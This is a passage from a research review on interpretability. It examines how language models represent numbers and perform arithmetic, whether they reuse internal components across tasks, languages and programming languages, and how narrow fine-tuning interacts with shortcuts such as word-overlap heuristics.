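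Fu and colleagues found spectral convergence in every language model and set of word embeddings they examined. The same spectral spikes appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The frequency of certain numbers can therefore produce a spike without any arithmetic.

The researchers prove that a spike is necessary for a linear probe to recover remainders, but not sufficient. Their proof places each number $n$ on a line at the position

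$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

where $n \bmod 10$ is the last digit and $\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$ is the rest of the number. Suppose $A$ is 5 and $B$ is 0.03. The numbers up to 999 then form ten compact groups, with those that end in 0 between 0 and 3, those that end in 1 between 5 and 8, and so on. If $B$ is 100 instead, the numbers from 0 to 9 occupy positions 0 to 45, the numbers from 10 to 19 occupy positions 100 to 145, and the last digits alternate along the whole line. The waves that repeat every ten numbers have the same total strength in both cases, because it depends only on $A$. But a linear probe can only divide the line into ten stretches, one for each last digit. In the second case, it can't get more than 10.9% of the numbers right, when guessing would get 10%.

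Fu and colleagues found something similar in a real network. They trained an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at a period of 10 than the transformer's, but probes could not recover remainders from them because the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit differed too much. When the researchers added residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward as in a transformer, the probes partly succeeded. The training data were the same throughout, so their breadth alone doesn't determine whether a network learns usable remainders.

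This criticism applies to any study that infers a mechanism from spikes alone. It weakens the GPT-2 study less, because Zhou's team also removed the waves and measured the effect. Probes also recover last digits almost perfectly from GPT-2's embeddings.

### What text teaches about numbers

To find out where usable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and changed what the networks could learn from the numbers in it. They measured the probes' success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

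$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

where $T$ is the number of possible remainders. A score of 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. For last digits, the unaltered text gave a kappa of 85.4%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

| Change to the training | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
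| Numbers can't interact with each other | 45.0% |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced with sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced independently at random | About 0% |

All these networks had nearly identical spikes, but their probes gave very different results. Replacing the numbers with sequences from other documents reduced the probe's accuracy to about 36%. This kept realistic patterns among the numbers but broke their connection to the surrounding words. Preventing numbers from interacting reduced accuracy less, so the words around a number seem to be an important source of information about its last digit. Other numbers in the same passage also provide information about it.

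The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, also mattered. The transformer's kappa was 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW. With either one, the networks learned some remainders much better than others. Muon gave 96.1% for telling odd numbers from even ones, but close to chance for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. Much larger models can learn these remainders. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, reached a kappa of 84.4% for division by 7 and 92.0% for division by 9.

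Usable remainders may help a network learn to add. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their networks on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one pretrained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one pretrained on random numbers. But the second network would also have missed almost everything else about numbers that can be learned from text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of remainders.

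### How the encoding of numbers matters

Networks can also learn usable remainders without any text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights only on addition. Probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with either optimizer when the numbers had up to nine digits, but did little better than chance when they had at most three. The three-digit networks' ability to solve new sums depended on the optimizer and the random seed. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to generalise and another never did.

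The explanation lies in how the networks received the numbers. Each token covered up to three digits, so a nine-digit number took three tokens. To add 482,915 and 731,406, the network has to add the last blocks, 915 and 406, which make 1,321. It writes 321 and carries 1 to the next block. In general, if $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching blocks and $\gamma_i$ is the incoming carry, the output block is

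$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000.$$

Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, the answer block's remainder when divided by any of them depends only on the remainders of the two input blocks and the carry. This is modular addition, the task Nanda's network solved by rotation. The networks also used the same table of vectors to read numbers and to choose an answer, so the pressure to get these remainders right acted directly on the embeddings.

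In the three-digit task, each number and each answer was a single token. No total exceeded 999, so the data would have been identical if the task had been addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. Nothing in the task made remainders after division by 2, 5 or 10 especially useful.

The nine-digit task also had far more varied data. There are only about 500,000 different three-digit sums, and each appeared about 1,000 times in training. To separate the two explanations, Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition with two encodings. Usable remainders appeared when tokens covered three digits, but not when they covered up to six, so that most numbers were single tokens. This is good evidence that encoding has an effect, although six-digit tokens require a much larger vocabulary, so each number appears less often in training.

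The base also matters. Training on six-digit addition in base 15 produced usable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance and the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and 5. Addition modulo 16 can't be split this way, because 16 isn't a product of two smaller coprime numbers (numbers that share no divisor other than 1). Fu and colleagues suggest that this is why base 16 was different. If so, wrapping round isn't enough to produce these features, because blocks in base 16 also wrap round.

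In the GPT-2 experiments, the network that learned to add from random weights was trained with every number and every answer as a single token, the encoding in which learning remainders is least useful. Its failure to learn them needn't be a general effect of narrow training, since narrow training on longer numbers reliably produces remainders. For addition, at least, the structure of the problem and how it is encoded matter as much as the breadth of training.

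### Neurons that follow simple rules

A pretrained model still has to combine remainders and rough sizes into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues studied this step in individual neurons. In the second half of Llama3-8B, they found a "bag of heuristics" in the MLP layers that raise the score of the right answer. Patching one neuron at a time showed that very few neurons mattered, and about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each arithmetic operation.

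For each of these neurons, the researchers mapped how strongly it responded to every pair of numbers up to 300. They compared the map with a list of possible rules:

- **Ranges.** A neuron responds when one of the numbers or the answer lies in a certain range. One neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, so it helps with "226 - 68 =".
- **Remainders.** A neuron responds when a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
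- **Digit patterns.** A neuron responds to certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Special cases.** Some neurons respond when both numbers are equal. In division, others favour a small set of unrelated answers.

Some neurons directly raise the scores of the answers that fit their rule. Others respond to just one of the two numbers and seem to pass information to later layers. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if at least 60% of the sums the rule predicted were among those to which the neuron responded most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

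The percentage is high partly because the list is long, with many overlapping ranges and remainders for 11 different divisors. The causal tests are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Switching off neurons from several rules relevant to a given sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from irrelevant rules.

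Nikankin and colleagues also checked why the model sometimes fails. On sums it got wrong, the neurons with matching rules raised the score of the correct answer by less in total than on sums it got right, even though there were slightly more of them. Some didn't respond when their rule applied, and others favoured the correct answer too weakly.

#### No earlier algorithm

Models trained on modular addition first memorised answers and later used an algorithm. To test for a similar change in language models, Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The earliest version that did well enough at arithmetic to study came after 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and it already relied on heuristic neurons. Switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage. The final set of neurons developed gradually, with no sign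 that it had replaced another mechanism or was being replaced by one. Fu and colleagues also saw gradual change in their own language models, where usable remainders improved steadily throughout pretraining.

However, Pythia is weak evidence about how models learn to add well, because the final model got only 30% of additions right, compared with 97% for Llama3-8B. It might never have reached the stage at which a general procedure would appear.

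#### Rules shared between operations

Arithmetic operations share many of their heuristic neurons. Nikankin and colleagues compared pairs of operations and found that, on average, 54% of the neurons that mattered for either operation mattered for both. Each neuron seems to follow only a local rule, so many of them are shared without being general. But the amount of overlap depends on how researchers select the neurons. A later study of Llama3-8B used a different method and found only 9% to 20% overlap between the top 100 neurons in each layer for addition and for subtraction.

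### Waves, digits and heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account. They propose that language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a shape that combines a straight line with several circles. In outline, the model's representation of $n$ is

$$h(n) \approx C\,\big[\,n,\; \cos(2\pi n/T_1),\; \sin(2\pi n/T_1),\; \cos(2\pi n/T_2),\; \sin(2\pi n/T_2),\,\dots\big],$$

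where the matrix $C$ places the shape in the model's activation space. The first entry gives the size of the number, and each pair of waves gives its position on a circle with period $T_i$. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models add by rotating around these circles, much as the narrowly trained network did for modular addition. If they are right, broad training on text and narrow training on modular sums lead to closely related procedures.

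The helix account and the heuristic account could describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the straight part of the helix would respond to a range of numbers. One that reads a circle of period 10 would respond to a certain last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as following a rule about digits. They argue that periodic features are only part of a larger mechanism with many kinds of rules. Settling the matter would require showing that the helix predicts which rules the neurons follow and where the model makes mistakes.

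#### One digit at a time

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, offer another way to group the neurons, by digit column. The title refers to separate modules for the units, tens and hundreds, not to addition that wraps round. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes the possible sums in one column, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3. They did this even in models that read and write a number like 347 as a single token, where nothing in the input marks the separate digits.

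The researchers tested the groups of neurons by swapping activations between sums. For example, Llama3-8B correctly gives 578 for 347 + 231. They ran it on this sum but replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512, which makes 773. If those neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, the answer changed exactly as intended 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. For the larger Llama3-70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

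Swapping the hundreds neurons in Llama3-8B raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%, while no other mixture of digits gained more than about 5 percentage points. However, the groups covered an average of about 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% to reproduce the model's performance, so many of the neurons in each digit's group may respond to that digit without doing much to produce it.

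Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of these groups. In a small check of the neurons most closely tied to each column, they found one in the units group that responded to even answers and one in the hundreds group that responded to answers from 900 to 999. A neuron that responds to a range or a remainder can thus carry information about a single digit. This makes the collection of rules look more organised, but the researchers describe the check as preliminary.

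#### The missing carry

An exact procedure for adding by columns also needs to carry, but the main experiments used only sums without a carry. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues swapped in units neurons from sums with a carry. For example, they put the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons also controlled the carry, the answer would become 582. Instead, the model shifted mostly towards answers like 572, with the new last digit but no carry. The carry must come from somewhere else in the network, and the study didn't find where.

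It is also possible that Llama3-8B has no separate carry. In GPT-2-XL, a rough total and an exact last digit were enough to determine the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose addition features are also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. If Llama3-8B works this way, replacing the last digit should usually move the answer to the nearest number with the new digit. That gives the same answer as keeping the tens digit fixed when the old and new digits are close together, but a different one when they are more than 5 apart. For example, the nearest number to 578 that ends in 2 is 582, whereas a system with independent digits would give 572. Testing only such cases would help distinguish the two accounts.

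The encoding also determines how much a model has to compute at once. A model that writes the entire answer as a single token must find all its digits in one pass. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that writes one digit per token, has to produce only the first digit in its first step. At that step, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that was prominent in only a few layers, and none for the units. They suggest that the tens group may check for a carry into the hundreds.

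This weakens the contrast between Quirke's small networks and the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. The small networks received numbers as separate digits, which are naturally added by carrying, while the language models received whole-number tokens, for which an estimate and a remainder are enough. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they might have reached a different conclusion with models that use single-digit tokens. Training a small adder on whole-number tokens, or pretraining a language model with single-digit tokens, would make the comparison fairer.

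### Learning to use zero

Another way to compare the two routes is to leave zero out of the training problems. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) trained networks the size of GPT-2 small on 10,000 short problems such as 4 + 9 - 8 + 8 = 13. Zero was never one of the numbers in a problem or its answer, and the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. The test problems all used zero, for example 3 - 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

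Zeng and colleagues first trained some of the networks to predict text. To keep arithmetic out of that text, they converted most numbers into words and removed documents that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=". This pretraining did not enable the networks to handle zero without examples. The networks had no such difficulty when the researchers withheld a different digit in a similar way, so the problem with zero wasn't simply that it had never appeared in a question.

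A procedure that counted along the number line should have covered zero, because zero lies between -1 and 1, which both occur as answers in this kind of training data. Either the networks didn't have such a procedure, or they couldn't connect the token for zero to the right place on the line. Broad training on text didn't make up for the missing examples with zero as the answer.

The networks improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of problems with zero, and the pretrained networks needed about half as many to reach the same accuracy. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that language supports mathematical discovery. However, the filtered text still contained number words, which could have taught the networks about quantities. Pretrained weights might also be easier to train on a new task for reasons unrelated to numbers. Pretraining on text without number words would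 help separate these explanations.

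## Shared components inside language models

If training on varied text leads to shared computation, a language model should use some of the same internal components for different tasks. To look for these components, some researchers map the circuit for each of two tasks and count the components that appear in both. Others get much stronger evidence by identifying a component's role in one task, then changing that component during another task and checking whether the answer changes as expected from that role.

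### Why overlap needs a baseline

The usual measure of overlap between two sets of components $A$ and $B$ is the number they share divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two random sets that each contain a fraction $q$ of a model's components will score about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.005 for the top 1%. But a score above chance is weak evidence that two tasks share a specialized mechanism, because some components help with almost everything a model does. Suppose two circuits have 30 components each, and the same 20 in both process the prompt and produce an answer whatever the task. The circuits then share 20 of 40 distinct components and score 0.5, even if the ten task-specific components in each are different.

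A better baseline is a task with the same input but a different computation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) maps one circuit for solving arithmetic expressions and another for a task that presents the same expressions but requires no calculation. If the two circuits overlap heavily, the overlap comes from the input, not the arithmetic. The study also uses problems written in number words, which change the input but keep the calculation the same.

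Tasks can also appear to share a mechanism because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads using symbolic prompts, then tested the effects of those heads on prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes or no, so the comparison can't distinguish a shared mechanism for weighing evidence from a shared mechanism for processing the answer.

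An intervention that transfers between tasks is stronger evidence of a shared component when the tasks have different answers. For example, if an edit learned from English prompts makes a model produce the right French word, the edit can't just be promoting an English answer. A failure to transfer is less informative, because the experimenter may have edited the wrong part of the model.

Components can also correspond without being the same. Trott lists five ways circuits in different models might match: function, position, when they develop, how they relate to other components, and geometry. The same distinctions apply within one model. For example, a model might use different attention heads to do the same job in two tasks, so that its method is similar for both but they share no component.

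### Names and colours in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes an early case of reuse between two tasks that look unrelated, in GPT2-Medium, an old and small OpenAI model. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a ring to" with the name that appears only once. In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them.

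The model solves both tasks in similar steps. In the names task, some heads detect that "Bob" appears twice, and "inhibition heads" use this to steer the later "mover heads" away from Bob. The mover heads then copy "Ann" into the output. In the colour task, similar heads detect that the question repeats the name of an object. "Content gatherer" heads pass this information to the mover heads, which copy a colour. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Two random sets of the same size would share about two heads.

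Merullo and colleagues also mapped two less similar tasks as baselines: choosing a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. They report that only 17–25% of the components in these circuits also appear in the names or colour circuits. However, about half of the baseline components are MLPs, which can't overlap because the names and colour circuits contain only attention heads. Counting only heads, the end-year task shares four of its nine with the colour task, and the capitals task shares four of its seven. The colour task shares 25 of its 28 heads with the names task. The overlap between names and colours is still clearly higher, but heads that copy words or detect repetition seem to be useful for many tasks.

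#### Repairing the colour circuit

GPT2-Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, though it always chose one of the three colours in the list. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones.

The researchers forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the intervention supplied information about which colours were wrong. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

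The inhibition heads provide better evidence of reuse. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore works in both tasks, although the model doesn't normally use it well for colours. The team speculates that information about which object the question is about reaches the inhibition heads too late. If so, the fixed order of a network's layers can stop it from reusing a useful component.

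The team picked the colour task because its solution looked similar to the one for names, so 78% isn't an estimate of the typical overlap between two tasks.

### Addition outside arithmetic

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found components reused across more varied text in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained an easier-to-interpret substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to trace how features affect one another on a given prompt, then tested their explanations by changing features in the original model.

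When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature helps produce a total ending in 5. The same feature is active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, for instance, it is active when a period starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, so it should end at minute 45.

The same feature also helps the model predict dates in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so adding 1959 to a volume number gives the year. For volume 36, the model predicts 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed as it would in ordinary addition, which is strong evidence that the two tasks share the feature.

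A model can also use the result of an addition as a step in a longer calculation. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the researchers' trace suggests that features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an answer, but also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. The model then correctly answers 27.

The feature for 6 and 9 is shared but also a heuristic, because it amounts to one entry in a lookup table and can't determine a whole sum. Like the rule about even numbers, it is useful for many tasks but not general.

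*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar combination. It finds that some of the heuristic neurons that matter most for arithmetic are shared across symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap was highest among a fairly small set of top-ranked neurons and fell when lower-ranked ones were included. Random sets would overlap more as they grew, so the pattern suggests a small shared core along with neurons specific to each format.

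### One operation in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small". They divided the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language, then changed each part separately.

Suppressing the features for opposites and activating features for synonyms taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model therefore uses some of the same components in all three languages, both for the operation and for the word it applies to.

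The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the edit worked, and the researchers used six times the normal level. Such strong edits show that the features can control the answer, but not how much they usually contribute. The features also varied in importance between languages. Of 27 multilingual features, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuits for all three.

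To see how common such features are, the team took paragraphs on many subjects and, for each pair of languages, measured the overlap between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation. Unrelated paragraphs served as the baseline. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Many shared features still had stronger direct connections to English outputs than to outputs in other languages.

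These cases may not be typical, because Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish successful ones and say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also treated the model's attention patterns as fixed, although part of the circuit for opposites seems to work by changing where the model attends.

### Programs as sums of parts

The most detailed tests of whether a model can recombine shared parts concern computer code. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, studied three choices in writing a program. The function $f$ is what the program computes, $\lambda$ is the programming language, and the strategy $s$ is either a loop or recursion, in which a program calls itself. They propose that the model's internal state $Z$ is approximately a sum of separate contributions:

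$$Z(f,\lambda,s) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s),$$

where $Z_0$ is common to all programming tasks. If this is right, changing the function from $f$ to $f^*$ should change the state by the same amount in any language:

$$Z(f^*,\lambda,s) - Z(f,\lambda,s) \approx Z_F(f^*) - Z_F(f).$$

An experimenter could then use programs in Java, C and other languages to measure the difference between adding a number's digits and multiplying them, and use that difference to change a program in Rust.

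To make such an edit, the researchers needed to know where a model stores its plan for a program. They ended every prompt with the same formatting instruction. After the model had read the whole prompt, they blocked its attention to the task description, so it could use only the information already passed to the closing instruction. They tested 26 models on 31 functions in 10 programming languages. The strongest coding models still wrote many correct programs, so their states at the closing instruction must have contained much of the plan.

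#### Transport, installation and composition

Christensen and colleagues calculated each function edit by averaging over languages other than the one they planned to edit:

$$\Delta_F = \operatorname{mean}_{\lambda' \ne \lambda}\big[\,\bar Z(f^*,\lambda') - \bar Z(f,\lambda')\,\big],$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average state over several prompts. They added the result to the stored vectors that the model reads when it attends to the closing instruction. The table shows the three tests for functions and languages.

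| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the edit provides |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | A function and a language | A different function |
| Installation | A language but no function | A function |
| Composition | Neither a function nor a language | Both, from two separate edits |

They also ran transport and installation tests for languages and strategies. A trial counted as a success only if the finished program passed six tests and had the property the edit was meant to provide.

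Four models passed: Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B from Google, Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba, and RWKV-7, a recurrent model with 13.3 billion weights. Edits measured in other languages generally worked almost as well as those measured in the target language. The models could also combine separate edits for function and language when the prompt specified neither. Combining edits for function, language and strategy was much less successful.

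These tests cover a small range of programs. Most conditions had 36 trials, made up of four functions in nine languages, and each function is a simple calculation on a number's digits, such as their sum or product. The researchers chose functions that the models could still program without access to the description, and they chose models that kept a usable plan at the closing instruction. The results show that reusable parts exist in these cases, but not how common they are.

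#### What the failures show

Pythia-6.9b, used as a control, showed no comparable reuse, so the edits don't work in every language model. Pythia was also trained on varied text, so broad pretraining doesn't guarantee a state that passes these tests. However, it was trained on little code, and any shared components might be elsewhere in the model.

Results from Mistral-Small-3.2, another language model, show why the location of the edits matters. Edits at the closing instruction weren't enough to override the task description while the model still had access to it, and without that access the model's ability to write code collapsed. Christensen and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out shared abstractions in models where edits at this location fail.

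Broad pretraining may not be the main source of the usable state either. The tested models had all received further training to follow instructions, and the pretrained versions, where available, did substantially worse without access to the task description. This comparison is confounded because the two kinds of model needed different prompts and the later training probably included more code. Architecture could also matter. The models that coped best without the description limit or replace ordinary attention in some layers, or are fully recurrent, so they depend more on carrying information forward.

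#### How separate the parts are

The sum of separate parts is only an approximation. When the team applied the edit for a loop from Haskell to a Java program, the result was valid Java, but its style was closer to Haskell than the model would normally use. The edit for strategy had also carried some information about the language. The edits worked less often when the prompts used different wordings of the same task. Averaging over several wordings seemed to help, probably because it removed details specific to one phrasing.

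Another experiment tested whether the models also represent changes to a function in a reusable way. The researchers measured the effect of four modifications, such as doubling the result or squaring each digit first. They applied each one to a function, language and wording that they hadn't used to measure it. RWKV-7 produced the correct program in 111 of 160 cases, Qwen in 88, and the two Gemma models in 71 and 48. None of the controls produced the intended function. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program contained a recognizable but incorrect attempt at the modification.

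These modifications are better evidence of general computation than a single swap of functions, because the models had to combine an operation with functions on which that operation hadn't been measured. But the modifications worked only at roughly the right strength. The tests show that the models can select and combine parts of a plan, but not how they carry it out. For example, each part of the state could act as an instruction that activates many separate rules.

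#### Learning a function from one language

If models share functions between languages, learning a function in one language should help in the others. Christensen and colleagues showed a model a single program, then copied the model's state at the closing instruction into a prompt that contained no program and asked for another language. Where the state contained enough information to reproduce the function, copying it worked in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Without the copied state, the models never succeeded.

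Averaging states from several source languages can lose an unusual step in a function. An invented function called "kanex" adds 1 to each digit of a number, then sums the results. Given the averaged state, Gemma-4-31B left out the added 1s and wrote the ordinary sum of digits in all ten target languages. It wrote the correct function in 42 of 50 cases when given a state from a single language.

The team also fine-tuned models on one invented function at a time, using only nine examples, all in Python. One function, "vantril", counts the different digits in a number. The stronger models could then write the function in several other languages. Pythia could write it only in Python, even though it could write other programs in some of those languages. We would expect the stronger models' transfer if they used a shared representation of functions across languages. It resembles the successful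 half of Park's experiment with invented cities, where learning through one task improved others. But counting different digits is simple, so the stronger models may already have known how to do it, and fine-tuning might have taught them only that it is called "vantril".

#### A toy dataset with a shared mechanism

To find out how such representations could arise, Christensen and colleagues built a small artificial dataset. Each sequence has one of three "functions", which determine the pattern of symbols, and one of eight "languages", which determine the tokens that represent them. One function repeatedly produces two random symbols and then, most of the time, their sum modulo 3. Each symbol usually appears as a token that all the languages share, and sometimes as one specific to a single language. The sequences also contain runs of blank tokens that give no information about the function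 or language.

The researchers trained two kinds of transformer to predict the next token. One could attend only to the current position and the seven before it, while the other had dense attention, so it could attend to the whole preceding sequence. Both came within 0.001 nats of the lowest possible loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the composition test, the success rate was 0.99 with the short attention window and 0.09 with dense attention.

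The dense network may have shared parts despite its low score. Even when its prompt specified the right function and language, it succeeded only 8% of the time once the researchers blocked access to the description. It had little information at the blank tokens for an edit to change, presumably because it could look back at the description whenever necessary. The network with the short window had to pass that information forward. Christensen and colleagues therefore conclude only that the dense network has no reusable representation at the blank tokens, and they say it could have one elsewhere.

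The dense network had four layers and the other had eight, so attention wasn't the only difference between them. But they had the same training data and almost the same loss, so neither the data nor the loss determines whether a network keeps a reusable state in a particular place. The successful network shows that predicting the next token can be enough to produce such a state. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the same process produced the states found in language models.

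### When the format changes the mechanism

A model may use different components for the same task depending on how the task is presented. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared tasks given as instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with tasks shown through examples, such as pairing Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris.

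For each format, they found the 20 attention heads that most increased the probability of the right answer when they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from informative prompts. Adding those averages together gives a "function vector" for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in H} \bar a_h^{\,t},$$

where $H$ is the set of heads and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is head $h$'s average output on task $t$. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task without any instruction or example. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

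The two formats mostly relied on different heads. Across about 50 simple tasks, they shared 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama models with 3 billion weights, and 4 in models with 8 billion. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms partly overlap.

Davidson and colleagues then built vectors from the heads for one format and the activations from the other. In most cases, instruction heads worked better with activations from examples than example heads did with activations from instructions. If both formats used the same mechanism, the direction of the swap shouldn't have mattered. Sets of unrelated or unimportant heads gave no improvement, so an arbitrary choice of heads doesn't explain the asymmetry.

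These heads help the model identify which task to do. The components that then recall a country's capital could still be the same for both formats. The researchers also point out that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists.

#### Arithmetic in numerals and words

Format also matters for arithmetic. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 language models on problems written in numerals and in words, and compared the top 1% of units for each format.

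| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the units in each circuit also belong to the other. This is far more than chance, but most of the important units are specific to one format. Models with more overlap between numerals and English words were more accurate on the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian.

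Sharing components might therefore help a model apply what it can do with numerals to problems in words. But poor accuracy could also reduce sharing. If a model usually gets Italian problems wrong, the units that affect its answers don't form a working arithmetic circuit, so they are less likely to match the units it uses for numerals. An intervention could test the first explanation by activating the components for numerals during a problem in words and checking whether accuracy improves.

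### Sharing in larger models

If the reply to the argument from breadth is right, larger models should share less between tasks, because they have more room for separate mechanisms. Some evidence from GPT-2 fits this. In a preliminary comparison, Merullo and colleagues found that the names and colour tasks shared five of their ten most important attention heads in GPT2-Large, but none in the larger GPT2-XL.

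However, five of the ten heads for the names task in GPT2-XL behaved the same way in the colour task, although they weren't among the most important heads there. The larger model seems to have more heads that can do the same job, and each task relies most heavily on different ones. If only the top heads are counted, the two tasks appear to share none.

Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one compares attention heads across tasks and the other compares features across translations.

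The studies also cover few model sizes. The work on circuits and function vectors mainly used GPT-2 models with up to about 1.5 billion weights and Llama models with 3 or 8 billion. The programming models had 13 to 31 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model among them, and Anthropic hasn't published its size. None of these studies measured how well an intervention transfers between tasks in models of several sizes trained on the same data, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of differences in training.

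## What happens when a broadly trained model learns a narrow task

Fine-tuning gives one network both kinds of training. A pretrained model already has many representations and procedures that might help with the narrow task, but it doesn't always use them well. GPT-2 learned to add with number embeddings from pretraining, and coding models that learned an invented function in Python could use it in other languages. The city network, however, didn't make good use of what it already had when it learned new cities from distances.

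The outcome of narrow training is hardest to predict when a shortcut and a general rule both fit the dataset, because it depends on which of the two that model learns more easily.

### Matching words instead of meanings

The best-known early case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that predicts implication whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise gets the first pair right and the second wrong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models rely on this word-overlap rule or on two narrower versions of it.

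The models learned the task from MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Of these, 2,158 support the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a second crude rule about words like "not" could account for them.

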